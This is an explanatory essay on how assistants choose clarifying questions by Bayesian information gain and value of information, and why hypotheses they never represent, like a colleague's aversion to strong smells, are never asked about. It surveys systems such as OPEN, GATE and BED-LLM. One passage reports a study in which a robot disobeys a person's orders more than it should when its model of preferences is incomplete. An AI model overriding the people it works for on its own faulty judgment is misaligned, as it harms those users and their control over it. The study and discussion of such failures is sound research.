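# Why clarifying questions miss what the questioner has not imagined

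## Why a questioner stays inside the possibilities it represents

A clarifying question is one that an assistant asks before acting on a request, to find out what the person wants. People leave a great deal unsaid in their requests. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the example of a request to book a flight to London that omits the budget, preferred departure time and tolerance for layovers. The assistant then has to ask or guess. The idea that software should weigh asking against guessing is old. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites principles by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, who advised designers to allow for uncertainty about a user's goals and to resolve the key uncertainties through dialogue, taking into account the burden of asking.

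Many systems now choose a question by listing what the user might want, assigning each possibility a probability, and calculating which question's answer is expected to narrow the possibilities most or improve the system's next action most. If the list omits something that matters to the user, the calculation gives the system no reason to ask about it, and the system can end the conversation completely confident in the wrong answer.

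### A lunch order

Suppose an office manager asks an assistant program to order lunch for a meeting. The program describes a lunch by its features, which are properties of an outcome that someone may care about, such as price, noise or smell. It uses only two features, cuisine (Thai or Italian) and price (low or high). A hypothesis is one complete guess about what the user wants, so the program has four: cheap Thai, expensive Thai, cheap Italian and expensive Italian. These four make up its hypothesis space, the set of all the hypotheses it can give any probability to.

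One colleague at the meeting cannot bear strong smells. The manager knows this and would turn down a pungent meal, but did not think to mention it. Smell is then an unrepresented feature, because it matters to the user but appears in none of the program's hypotheses. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. Roubing Tang, Sabina Sloman and Samuel Kaski, in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025), define a class of models as misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true output. Here, no setting of cuisine and price reproduces the manager's verdicts on lunches, because the manager would accept a mild-smelling cheap Thai meal and refuse a pungent one.

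At the start of the conversation, cuisine and price are known unknowns, things the system represents and is uncertain about. Smell is an unknown unknown because it matters but the system registers no uncertainty about it. Donald Rumsfeld made the two terms famous in 2002. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) applies them to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and credits Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost for the distinction. In that paper, known unknowns are errors made with low confidence, and unknown unknowns are errors made with high confidence. For example, a classifier may confidently mislabel white dogs because its training pictures included none. As this example suggests, an unknown unknown need not involve a missing feature. A lunch program could represent the number of guests and be certain that twelve are coming when fifteen are.

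### How a system scores a question

The program begins with a probability p(h) for each hypothesis h, called the prior. It asks a question q, hears an answer a, and revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

p(h | a, q) = p(a | h, q) × p(h) / p(a | q)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of h after the program receives the answer a. The likelihood, p(a | h, q), is the probability that a user for whom h is true would answer a. The denominator, p(a | q), is the overall probability of that answer, which the program computes by summing p(a | h, q) × p(h) over all its hypotheses. Dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to 1. When the program asks another question, the posterior becomes the new prior.

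To compare questions the program needs a measure of uncertainty, and the usual one is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p(h) log₂ p(h), in units of bits. Four equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a certainty has none. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which the program expects the answer to lower its entropy:

EIG(q) = H(prior) − Σ p(a | q) × H(posterior after a)

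where the sum runs over the possible answers. The program computes every term from its own beliefs, a point that Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, make when they warn that errors in belief carry over into the choice of later experiments. The user contributes nothing until the program has already picked its question.

"Thai or Italian?" has two equally likely answers, and either answer leaves two equally likely hypotheses. The answer therefore reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. The gain from "Cheap or expensive?" is also 1 bit, for the same reason.

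An equivalent formula takes the entropy of the answer and subtracts the average entropy that would remain if the true hypothesis were known. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a guessing game in which a language model tries to identify a famous person. In its illustrative figures, "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the person were known, for a gain of 0.80. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" scores 0.89 minus 0.88, or 0.01, because the answer would be almost as hard to predict if the person were known. To score well, a question needs answers that differ from one hypothesis to another.

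Value of information replaces entropy with the quality of the action that follows. Let U(h, x) be the utility of action x when h is true, and let V(p) be the best expected utility available under beliefs p, which is the largest value of Σ p(h) U(h, x) that any action x can reach. Then

VoI(q) = Σ p(a | q) × V(posterior after a) − V(p)

Dong and colleagues subtract a cost c for each question, ask the question with the highest net value, and stop when no question has a net value above zero. Expected information gain and value of information can disagree. If every Italian kitchen in town is closed, asking "Thai or Italian?" still gains 1 bit but has no value, because the program will order Thai either way. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prefer value of information in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* because expected information gain ignores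 the reward from the task.

### Why the smell question scores zero

Suppose a hypothesis h*, such as "cheap Thai, and nothing that smells", has a prior of zero. In Bayes' rule the numerator for h* is p(a | h*, q) × 0, so the posterior is zero after any answer that the program considers possible. That posterior becomes the next prior, so no sequence of such answers can raise h* above zero. This is why statisticians advise against giving a prior of zero to anything short of a logical contradiction. The argument doesn't cover an answer that every hypothesis rules out, such as "sandwiches" in reply to "Thai or Italian?". The denominator is then also zero, so Bayes' rule gives no posterior, and the program has to ignore the answer, stop or change its hypotheses.

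The other step concerns the question. Suppose the answer to q depends only on an unrepresented feature. The hypotheses do not mention that feature, so each of them gives an answer a the same probability, r(a). The overall probability of a is then also r(a), and Bayes' rule reduces to

p(h | a, q) = r(a) × p(h) / r(a) = p(h)

The questioner's beliefs do not change, whatever the user replies. Their entropy does not fall, so the expected information gain is zero. The best action does not change either, so the value of information is zero, and it becomes negative once the burden of asking is subtracted.

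For the lunch program, let utility be 1 if the meal matches the user's cuisine and price, and 0 otherwise. The scores below give the gain in bits first and the value of information second.

| Point in the conversation | "Thai or Italian?" | "Cheap or expensive?" | "Does anyone mind strong smells?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 bit, 0.25 | 1 bit, 0.25 | 0 bits, 0 |
| After "Thai" | 0 bits, 0 | 1 bit, 0.5 | 0 bits, 0 |
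| After "Thai" and "cheap" | 0 bits, 0 | 0 bits, 0 | 0 bits, 0 |

With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the program asks about cuisine, then price, and stops. It now gives "cheap Thai" a probability of 1 and calculates an expected utility of 1. It orders a fish curry with shrimp paste, and the colleague leaves the room.

Planning further ahead does not make the smell question worth asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* points out that a question can be worth asking because it makes later questions worthwhile, and the table contains an example. If each question costs 0.3, a program that looks one question ahead would ask nothing, because the opening question is worth only 0.25. Yet asking both questions raises the expected utility from 0.25 to 1 for a total cost of 0.6. The smell question has no such delayed benefit because it leaves the program's beliefs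 unchanged, so any plan available after asking it was available before.

The result depends on the answer having the same probability under every hypothesis. Suppose the program assumes that 20 per cent of people who want Thai food mind strong smells, against 40 per cent of those who want Italian. Asking about smell then gains about 0.03 bits of information, but only about cuisine. If the answer is "yes", the program raises its probability for Italian from one half to two thirds, and it may well still order something strong-smelling, such as a gorgonzola pizza.

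*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for automated science. A system has a theory and two possible experiments. According to the theory, experiment A gives readings scattered around an unknown quantity θ, and experiment B gives readings scattered around zero. In reality, B's readings centre on some other value. The theory's only uncertainty is about θ, so the expected information from A is ½ log(1 + v/σ²), where v is the remaining variance in the estimate of θ and σ² is the variance of the noise. This stays above zero however often the system repeats A. The expected information from B is exactly zero, because the theory treats its outcome as unrelated to θ. A system that always runs the experiment with the most expected information therefore repeats A forever and never sees the one result that would contradict its theory. Unlike the lunch program,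 which runs out of questions, this system keeps going and grows steadily more confident, a state that Ma and colleagues describe as "locally decisive yet globally wrong".

Their proof covers one small constructed case, but they also measured the effect of the problem on 400 simulated physical systems, with a limit of 32 experiments. Choosing experiments where the candidate theories disagreed recovered the exact mechanism in 57.75 per cent of cases. Their own method, which proposes a change to the theory together with an experiment to test whether the change is needed, reached 89.5 per cent. In 200 further simulations, the true mechanism lay beyond any change the method could express. The method correctly reported that its library was insufficient in 88 per cent of these and endorsed a false theory in 5.5 per cent, so a system can evidently detect that something is missing without being able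 to describe it.

Statisticians know this problem from designing experiments. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that the classic justification for expected information gain assumes that the data come from the model. When the model is misspecified, the measure can favour experiments that look highly informative but turn out not to be. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) calls the field "intrinsically model-based" and suggests augmenting the model as a natural remedy, which assumes that somebody knows what to add.

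Whether the assumption does any harm depends on the setting. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2017) models the questions people ask in a version of the game Battleship. Each hypothesis is an arrangement of three ships on a 6-by-6 board, and because the rules fix every legal arrangement, the truth must be among them. Office life and software offer no such guarantee. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that asks multiple-choice questions to work out which program a user wants. It assumes that the intended program is in a finite list of candidates, requires the options to cover that list, and stops when all the remaining candidates behave alike. In the paper's example, a user wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own, and one of the options is "None of the above". Even that option stands for programs on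 the list, including one that spares whoever is furthest to the left. A user who chose it because she wanted something unlisted would steer the tool towards a program she had never thought of. The tool reached perfect accuracy in tests, a result that applies to users whose intended programs are on the list.

False certainty can also affect whether a robot obeys orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that infers a person's preferences from the person's orders and disobeys when it expects another action to serve the person better. When the robot's model lacked some of the features the person cared about, it disobeyed more than it should have, and in some cases it would have done better to follow orders blindly. Extra, irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, so the researchers recommend erring towards a richer model.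 This is sensible, but adding features helps with the smell problem only if smell is one of them.

### Three failures that look alike

A manager who returns to a room full of curry knows only that the assistant never asked. At least three different faults could explain why.

The feature may be absent from the system's vocabulary, as in the lunch program. The proof then applies in full, and the system literally cannot ask about the feature, because a system whose fixed list of features omits smell assigns zero probability to every hypothesis about smell.

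An assistant that runs on a language model can in principle express any feature, including "nobody should have to smell the food", but it may make too few guesses to produce an improbable one. Suppose the model would mention smell in 1 guess out of 100, and the assistant works from 20 independent guesses about what the manager wants. The chance that none mentions smell is 0.99 to the power of 20, or about 82 per cent. The assistant would need 299 guesses for a 95 per cent chance of mentioning smell at least once. Real models probably do worse than this, since Choudhury and colleagues found that a model's initial guesses are typically far too concentrated on a few possibilities, even with careful prompting. Many text generators also discard the least probable continuations, which reduces a small probability to zero.

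For a language model, then, "cannot ask" means "is unlikely to ask." But once the model has made its guesses, the proof applies to that set exactly as it does to the lunch program. The model might draft the question "Does anyone mind strong smells?", but if no guess in the current set mentions smell, the question scores zero and loses to any question that divides the set. Some systems therefore redraw their hypotheses as the conversation goes on. Filbry and colleagues do so in a guessing game that allows any animal, and they call the step a necessary deviation from strict Bayesian updating. It is necessary because Bayes' rule never raises a hypothesis's probability from zero. They also found that language models generally violate the rule. Recent reasoning models with access to code come close to exact posteriors, but more exact updating does not add a missing hypothesis.

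The remaining possibility is that the system represents the feature and still does not ask, which is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the lunch program has a third feature, smell, and assigns a probability of 1 in 100 that somebody minds strong smells. Suppose also that everyone else dislikes the only odourless meal, so the program will not order it as a precaution. After "Thai" and "cheap", the smell question gains 0.08 bits, and its value is one hundredth of the harm it would prevent. If a pungent meal does 1 unit of harm, measured in utility, the question is worth 0.01, which is less than the 0.05 lost by asking, so the program does not ask. If the harm is 10 units, the question is worth 0.10 and the program asks.

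A questioner may also stay silent out of habit. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten language models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones 60 to 80 per cent of the time. When asked to answer the questions, the models gave an answer and nothing else in 80 to 95 per cent of responses, and even those most inclined to seek clarification did so for only about 5 per cent of ambiguous questions. The gap is large, but it is weaker evidence of habit than it seems. The models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so some of the apparent recognition is a readiness to say "ambiguous", and the instructions told them to answer directly. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old. More recent evidence points the same way, though. Nguyen-Hien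 and colleagues report that general-purpose reasoning agents asked for clarification less often as the researchers raised their reasoning effort.

Raising the stakes, or rewarding the system for asking, can help when it already represents smell. Drawing more guesses can help when the system could guess smell but is unlikely to. None of these has any effect when the system works from a fixed list that leaves smell out, because smell then has to be added from outside.

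### What a free answer can add

The missing fact may come from the user. An open-ended question lets the user answer in free words instead of choosing among listed options, and those words can carry information that nobody asked for. The manager might reply to a question about cuisine with "Thai, but one of us can't bear strong smells." In an experiment in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023), people typed free replies to yes-or-no questions, and some also explained why the thing was unavailable, mentioned an alternative or asked a question back. The experiment used short invented situations, so it shows that people volunteer information, but not how often they would volunteer the particular fact that an assistant lacks.

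Many systems close this channel on purpose. Dong and colleagues restrict their agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions because a short list of answers keeps the computation manageable. If the manager can only answer yes or no, she has no way to mention the colleague.

Even with an open channel, a questioner may be unable to use the whole reply. If the lunch program receives the full reply and updates by Bayes' rule, the word "Thai" rules out the Italian hypotheses. The remark about smells is equally improbable under cheap Thai and expensive Thai, so it cancels, just as r(a) did in the proof, and the program ends up with the beliefs it would have had after "Thai" alone. To use the remark, the program would have to split each Thai hypothesis into versions with and without the strong smell and divide the probability between them, but Bayes' rule provides no way to change the hypothesis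 space. Some systems have a separate procedure for this. For example, the robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) tries to learn a new feature when its existing ones explain a person's behaviour poorly.

The program also cannot predict how useful an open-ended question would be. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues estimate the value of a question by drawing an intention from the assistant's current beliefs, simulating the answer of a user who has that intention, and measuring how much the assistant's next action improves. A simulated manager who wants only cheap Thai food is unlikely to mention a colleague's nose. "Is there anything else I should know?" therefore gets a low score, because it is useful for drawing out information that the simulated users are unlikely to give. An assistant that relies on the score will ask it only if a designer has scripted it.

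## OPEN: questions about ten features fixed in advance

The designer of the lunch program chose its two features. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN (Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language), a system that learns which news articles a person would like to read. In OPEN, a language model, GPT-4, chooses the features and words the questions, while a separate statistical model tracks the person's preferences and decides what to ask. The researchers split the work because earlier Bayesian methods mostly handled simple tasks with known features, whereas language models could name features in many domains but often asked uninformative questions.

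GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model might well write a better list. OPEN is still worth studying because its hypothesis space is explicit and fixed.

### How OPEN picks a question

Before the user types anything, GPT-4 is prompted to list ten topics that may affect which article someone reads, starting with the one most likely to interest them. The ten topics, shortened here, were politics, technology, health, business, sport, the arts, travel, food, science and careers.

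That list covers a newspaper's subjects reasonably well, but the instruction asked for topics, so it omits an article's length, difficulty and political slant. The instruction also excluded any feature on which the user's preference would be obvious. If GPT-4 assumes that everyone wants recent news, it leaves out recency, and a reader who enjoys old articles is never asked about it.

The statistical model describes each article x by ten numbers, φ(x), one for each topic. It describes the user by ten weights, θ, which record how much the user likes each topic. The appeal of an article is θ·φ(x), which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The probability that the user picks article a over article b is

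p(a over b | θ) = σ(θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a user has weights of 1 for science, 0.5 for technology, −0.5 for sport and 0.2 for food. An article on science and technology has an appeal of 1.5, and one on sport and food has an appeal of −0.3. The difference is 1.8, so the user picks the first article with a probability of about 0.86.

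A hypothesis in OPEN is one complete set of ten weights. The prior for the weight of topic i is

θᵢ ~ wᵢ × N(0, s²), with wᵢ = 1.2 − 0.12i

Here N(0, s²) is a bell curve centred on zero with variance s², and i is the topic's place in GPT-4's ranking. The formula makes sense if i counts from 0, so that the multiplier falls from 1.2 for the top topic to 0.12 for the tenth. Handa and colleagues let the weights near the top of the list vary more because they assume that people differ more over important features.

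Each question offers two options, and each option combines exactly two of the ten topics, which allows 45 options and 990 pairs of different options. OPEN picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 turns the pair into a sentence and invents a sample article for each option, and the user chooses A or B. OPEN then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the Bradley–Terry probability of that choice as the likelihood. The exact calculation is too hard, so OPEN approximates it with a sample of imaginary users, each with ten weights. It gives more influence to those whose weights made the answer likely, fits a bell curve to the reweighted sample, and draws new imaginary users from the curve.

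### Where an eleventh feature would have to go

Suppose a reader enjoys all ten topics but gives up on anything long. OPEN cannot learn this, because φ has no number for length, θ has no weight for it, and the options never mention it. Redrawing the imaginary users does not help, because each new one has weights for only the same ten topics. The reader cannot explain this either, because she can only reply A or B.

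A designer could not add length to the bottom of the list without changing the prior either. The features are numbered from 0, so the eleventh has i = 10 and a multiplier of 1.2 − 0.12 × 10 = 0. Every imaginary user would then have a weight of zero on length, and no answer could change it.

The lunch program had only four hypotheses, while OPEN has infinitely many. OPEN's prior rules out no combination of the ten weights, so enough answers can correct any mistake about how much the user likes sport. The proof about the smell question still applies, so a question whose answer depended only on length would yield no information.

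A feature missing from OPEN's list can also distort what it learns about the listed ones, because the user's answers still reflect the missing feature. For example, GPT-4 might illustrate the politics option with an article called "Inside the Senate: A Complete History". If the user turns it down because it sounds long, OPEN records the refusal as evidence that she dislikes politics.

### What the user study measured

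Handa and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants. Each arm of the study had between 39 and 48 people. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. They saw only the headline and opening of each article. The articles ranged from "What to Cook This Week" to coverage of the war in Myanmar. After each answer, the researchers tested how many of the 15 choices the system could predict. They scored each method by adding up its improvement in accuracy over time, which favors methods that learn quickly.

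The study varied who chose the questions, how the user saw them and who made the predictions.

| What the researchers compared | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN's predictions against GPT-4's | OPEN's questions | OPEN predicted better |
| OPEN's pairwise questions against GPT-4's | OPEN's predictions | OPEN's questions worked better |
| Questions in words against bare lists of features | OPEN's choice of questions and its predictions | Users did significantly worse with the bare lists |
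| GPT-4's open-ended questions against pairwise ones from either source | GPT-4's predictions | Open-ended questions worked far better |
| The whole of OPEN against GPT-4 asking open-ended questions and predicting | Nothing | OPEN did better |

The results support keeping explicit track of a user's weights. Given the same questions and answers, GPT-4 predicted the choices less well than the simple linear model did. The evidence that ten topics are enough is much weaker. The study covered only one task, in which a list of newspaper topics was always likely to do well. Its test also could not detect some omissions. For example, a reader who gives up on long articles sees only headlines and openings in the test, so she may well choose by topic, and OPEN's predictions would look accurate even though it had missed her preference about length.

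The success of open-ended questions suggests the opposite. A choice between A and B carries at most 1 bit of information, while a typed sentence can name several likes and dislikes, including some outside the ten fixed features. The study does not show which of these advantages mattered. It also could not test free answers with the better predictor, because OPEN's update accepts only a choice between two options. Handa and colleagues suggest combining free answers with that predictor in future work.

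### The open-ended questioner and its agenda

The open-ended questioner came from an earlier project by four of the same researchers. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, introduced Generative Active Task Elicitation, or GATE, in which a language model questions a person about a task and then predicts the person's decisions. GATE has no list of features and calculates no information gain. Its prompt simply asks for the most informative question, given the conversation so far. The researchers tried three kinds of question:

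- An invented case for the user to judge, such as a made-up article on fusion cooking.
- A yes-or-no question, such as whether the user enjoys articles about health.
- An open-ended question, such as what hobbies the user has and why they appeal.

Users could answer any of the questions at whatever length they liked. The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 in each arm. It covered three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which strings look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 asked the questions and made the predictions. The researchers compared GATE with a written description of the user's preferences and, for articles only, with two methods in which users rated existing articles. In the version of the paper published in 2025, open-ended questions beat these alternatives on articles and email addresses and matched the written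 description on stealing bread. When the researchers repeated the predictions with GPT-4o, a later model, open-ended questions still did better on articles but did worse on email addresses.

Li and colleagues also asked users how far the chatbot had raised issues they hadn't previously considered. Users reported more of this for stealing bread and email addresses, which have trickier edge cases, than for articles. This is evidence that a questioner can raise issues the user hasn't imagined, but it doesn't show that a system can ask about things it has missed itself. GPT-4's training data probably included a great deal about email addresses, so it can ask whether a plus sign is allowed when the user has never thought about it. The long-article case is the opposite, because the reader knows her preference and the system has no information about it.

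She might mention it in a free reply, but the questioner then has to follow up on it. In the OPEN study, some people complained that GPT-4's open-ended questions were repetitive. One wrote that the chatbot missed much of the input, "as though it had its own 'agenda'", and another that it kept asking exactly the same question. Handa and colleagues checked the transcripts and agreed. They attributed the problem to the model relying too much on what it already assumed about users.

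A questioner can also get stuck on one answer. Li and colleagues tested Mixtral, an open-source model, and published a conversation with a user who liked post-apocalyptic fiction. The model asked about nothing else for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, the model asked whether running might build resilience in a post-apocalyptic world. The design allowed the model to change the subject, and its prompt told it to prefer breadth to depth.

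### What the coverage ratings reveal

In both studies, participants rated how well the conversation had covered their preferences, before and after they saw the test cases. In the OPEN study, people who had answered GPT-4's pairwise questions gave high ratings at first. After they saw the real articles, the rating for this method fell significantly relative to the others, and the high initial ratings did not come with better predictions.

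Li and colleagues found a similar fall among people who had written their own descriptions, so their omissions did not come from a questioner. On a scale from 1 to 7, average coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 for articles and from 5.4 to 4.8 for stealing bread. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

These people seem to have had few doubts until a concrete example reminded them of something missing, much as the lunch program reaches certainty without taking smell into account. So when a user says that an assistant has asked about everything important, that is poor evidence that it has. A designer would learn more by showing the user some real outcomes before asking.

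The fall in ratings is imperfect evidence, partly because the wording of the question changed. Users first rated how comprehensively the chatbot had characterised their preferences, then how well it had covered the important aspects of the examples. A conversation could capture someone's tastes quite well without touching on Myanmar, and the second rating would still fall. The second rating also reflects only the omissions that the examples happen to expose. Our impatient reader, shown only headlines and openings, might give high marks both times.

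Self-reports were unreliable even about features on the list. Handa and colleagues asked users to rank the ten topics by importance, but the rankings predicted users' choices less accurately than the weights OPEN had learned. This may be partly because a ranking leaves out how much more one topic matters than another.

### Would growing uncertainty reveal a missing feature?

Handa and colleagues list the fixed feature space among their limitations and suggest that, as the model's uncertainty increases, it could look for new features that better explain the user's answers. Adding features is a good idea, but uncertainty is a bad signal for when to do it.

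We can see why by reducing the model to a single weight, for science, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each question asks the user to choose between a science article and one on another subject. The user ignores the subject and always picks the shorter article, which is the science one half the time. The figures below follow from the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Answers so far | Estimated weight | Variance |
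|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| One for science | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Two for science | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| One for science, one against | 0 | 0.70 |
| Five for science, five against | 0 | 0.30 |

The variance falls whatever the user answers. It falls slightly further when the second answer contradicts the first than when it agrees, and the program treats the inconsistency as noise. After ten answers unrelated to science, its estimate that the user is indifferent to science is much more certain than at the start.

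The same holds for all ten weights. Multiplying a bell curve by the Bradley–Terry probability of an answer never makes the curve wider in any direction. OPEN fits a new bell curve after every answer, so if the calculation were exact, no answer could increase its uncertainty about the weights. The proposed trigger would go off only because of approximation errors.

"Uncertainty" could instead mean uncertainty about the user's next choice, whose predicted probability stays near 50 per cent in this example. That is a better signal, although a user who really is indifferent to science produces the same figure. The signal also fails when the missing feature is correlated with a listed one. If GPT-4's invented political articles always sound long, the user rejects every one, and OPEN predicts her answers increasingly well. But it will later withhold a short political bulletin that she would have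 liked. And if every article in the questions sounds equally short, her answers don't reflect the missing preference at all.

A more promising test is whether adding a feature would explain the answers better. Suppose adding length raised the probability the model gives to each of the ten answers from 0.5 to 0.9. The full set of answers would then be about 350 times as probable under the new model as under the old one (0.9¹⁰ divided by 0.5¹⁰), even though the old model was becoming more certain.

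*Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) uses a comparison of this kind to build predictive models. A language model proposes a feature to replace one on the current list, and the method tends to keep it if the new list makes the data more probable. If the language model proposes features without seeing the data, many are irrelevant and the search is slow. If it sees all the data, the paper's calculation reduces to accepting every suggestion, including bad ones.

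*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) applies a similar idea to robots. A language model compares a movement that a person has demonstrated with the one the robot computes as best from its current features. The model then names a feature that could account for the difference and writes code to measure it. The mismatch that prompts a new feature can appear even when the robot is certain, but only if the missing feature makes a visible difference in the demonstration.

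### Feature lists since OPEN

Fixed feature lists have remained common. *FaST* (2025) shows a language model the situations and choices in a set of preference data and asks it for features that describe the choices, not the people who make them. This improves on OPEN, which gives its model only a description of the task, because the model sees actual options. But the list still has no obvious way to include a concern peculiar to one person. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) learns from many users in turn, using a linear model much like OPEN's. It treats the features as known and only the weights as unknown, so more users would help it learn the weights but would not add features.

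An omission can also carry over into the final answer. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), one model gathers a profile of the user and another writes a reply from it. The second model is instructed to use only the preferences in the profile and neutral defaults for anything else. This keeps the model from inventing preferences, but it also means the model uses a default for any preference the questions missed.

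Some newer systems draw their features from the available options. *GUIDE* (Tiwari and Jabarian, 2026) gives its Bayesian questioner preference dimensions based on data about the alternatives, which in its tests were investment portfolios. Early in a conversation, GUIDE's recommendations were closer to the best choice than those from earlier methods, language models alone, or versions of GUIDE with parts removed. However, the users were simulated, and a simulated investor is unlikely to raise a concern missing from its description.

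*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) comes closer to an adaptive list. Its system, CLIPR, gives a language model a set of sample situations and the conversation so far, and has it identify dimensions of preference that the user has not settled. A dimension qualifies only if the options in at least one sample differ along it. For a robot serving drinks, sweetness might qualify once the user has asked for cold drinks. The list can therefore change after every reply, but it is still limited by the samples, so smell would not qualify if every sample lunch were mild.

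*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for gaps in what people demonstrate. Features that a person cares about and demonstrates well should vary little across demonstrations, so the robot treats wide variation in a feature as a sign that it has learned too little about it. The robot then names the feature and asks for a demonstration that addresses it. This method recovered people's preferences significantly better than random queries. The robot can detect variation only in features it already measures, so it can find neglected features but not missing ones.

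Others have dropped the list of weighted features. For example, when Choudhury and colleagues tested their system on film recommendations, each hypothesis was a written paragraph about a person's tastes, and the system renewed its set of hypotheses at each turn.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) keeps the weights but lets users inspect them. After each choice between two options, the system displays plain statements of what it would infer, and the user can confirm or edit each one. This could catch the mistake about politics, because the reader would see the false inference and correct it. But each statement concerns a dimension the system has already discovered, and the preference model ignores everything else. If length is not among those dimensions, the reader can deny that she dislikes politics, but the system still can't explain why she turned the article down.

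## BED-LLM, REVOIR and GOOD: rewriting the list of possibilities during the conversation

OPEN fixes its ten topics before the conversation starts, and the user's answers can't add another. A language model can instead write each hypothesis as text, such as the name of an animal or a paragraph about someone's taste in films, and write new ones after every answer. BED-LLM, REVOIR and GOOD all work this way. Smell can therefore be added to the list partway through a conversation, but the user or the model still has to come up with it.

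### How BED-LLM renews its list

BED-LLM takes its name from Bayesian experimental design, the practice of choosing experiments by calculations such as expected information gain. Choudhury and colleagues tested it mainly on 20 Questions, a game in which a player tries to identify a hidden target with at most 20 yes-or-no questions. Each turn has five steps:

1. The language model reads the questions and answers so far and lists names that might fit them. The system aims for at least 15.
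2. The system checks each name against every earlier answer by having the model estimate how probable that answer would be if the name were the target. It discards a name if any answer has a probability below 0.2. It keeps names from the previous turn that fit the latest answer, and if too few names survive, it repeats the listing up to three times.
3. The system gives every surviving name the same probability.
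4. The model drafts 15 questions, and the system calculates the expected information gain of each one over the surviving names.
5. The system asks the question with the highest gain and adds the answer to the record.

The check in step 2 matters because language models often ignore text they have just been given. In one game, the answers had established that the target was male and associated with civil rights or social justice. GPT-4o-mini then listed 15 names, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, and the check removed both.

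When only one name remains, the system asks whether that is the target. A wrong guess uses up one of the 20 questions, but the "no" goes into the record and the model must write a new list. The system therefore finds out that its certainty was false while it can still recover, whereas the lunch program gets no such warning before the food arrives.

### The overconfident prior

The check can only remove names, so the model has to supply every name on the list, and its guesses lack variety. Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 independent guesses about a famous person after two rounds of questions. The guesses were concentrated on a handful of people, such as Vincent van Gogh, even though the prompt told the model to brainstorm a varied pool and avoid the most famous names. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve the problem.

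BED-LLM widens the list in several ways. The model writes names in batches, so it generates each name with the earlier ones in context. The prompt tells it to identify features that the clues leave open and to vary the names along them. BED-LLM also uses a higher temperature than usual for 20 Questions, removes duplicates, and gives each name equal probability instead of using the model's own probabilities.

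These measures would make the model more likely to ask about smell. The earlier estimate that 20 guesses have an 82 per cent chance of missing it assumed that the guesses were independent, but a model that has already written 19 versions of "cheap Thai" may write something different for the twentieth. Equal weighting also helps. If 1 lunch out of 15 on the list rules out strong smells, it gets a probability of 1 in 15, not the 1 in 100 the model might have given it. The smell question then gains 0.35 bits of information instead of 0.08.

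But a question that splits the 15 lunches almost evenly yields nearly 1 bit of information, so the system asks about smell only after it runs out of better questions. Equal weighting also exaggerates every other rare concern the model lists.

The questions themselves can be too narrow. BED-LLM can show the model the current list and ask for questions that split it roughly evenly. Choudhury and colleagues warn that this risks overfitting to the list. If all 15 lunches differ only in cuisine and price, the model will draft questions about cuisine and price. They found that showing the list worked well for 20 Questions but less well for film tastes, where the descriptions overlap. BED-LLM can instead show the model only the conversation, but it still scores the questions against the list.

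### What BED-LLM achieved

The researchers tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. They told the questioner only the target's category. The table shows the percentage of targets that GPT-4o identified by the end of the game.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting for the next question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Prompting the model to reason before each question | 62 | 63 | 49 |
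| BED-LLM without the check against earlier answers | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM choosing the question with the least predictable answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The standard errors are between 3 and 5 points. Across all models and categories, BED-LLM beat plain prompting by an average of 37.4 points. Without the check, GPT-4o did worse than plain prompting on animals and things, so calculating information gain over a list full of contradictions can be worse than not calculating it.

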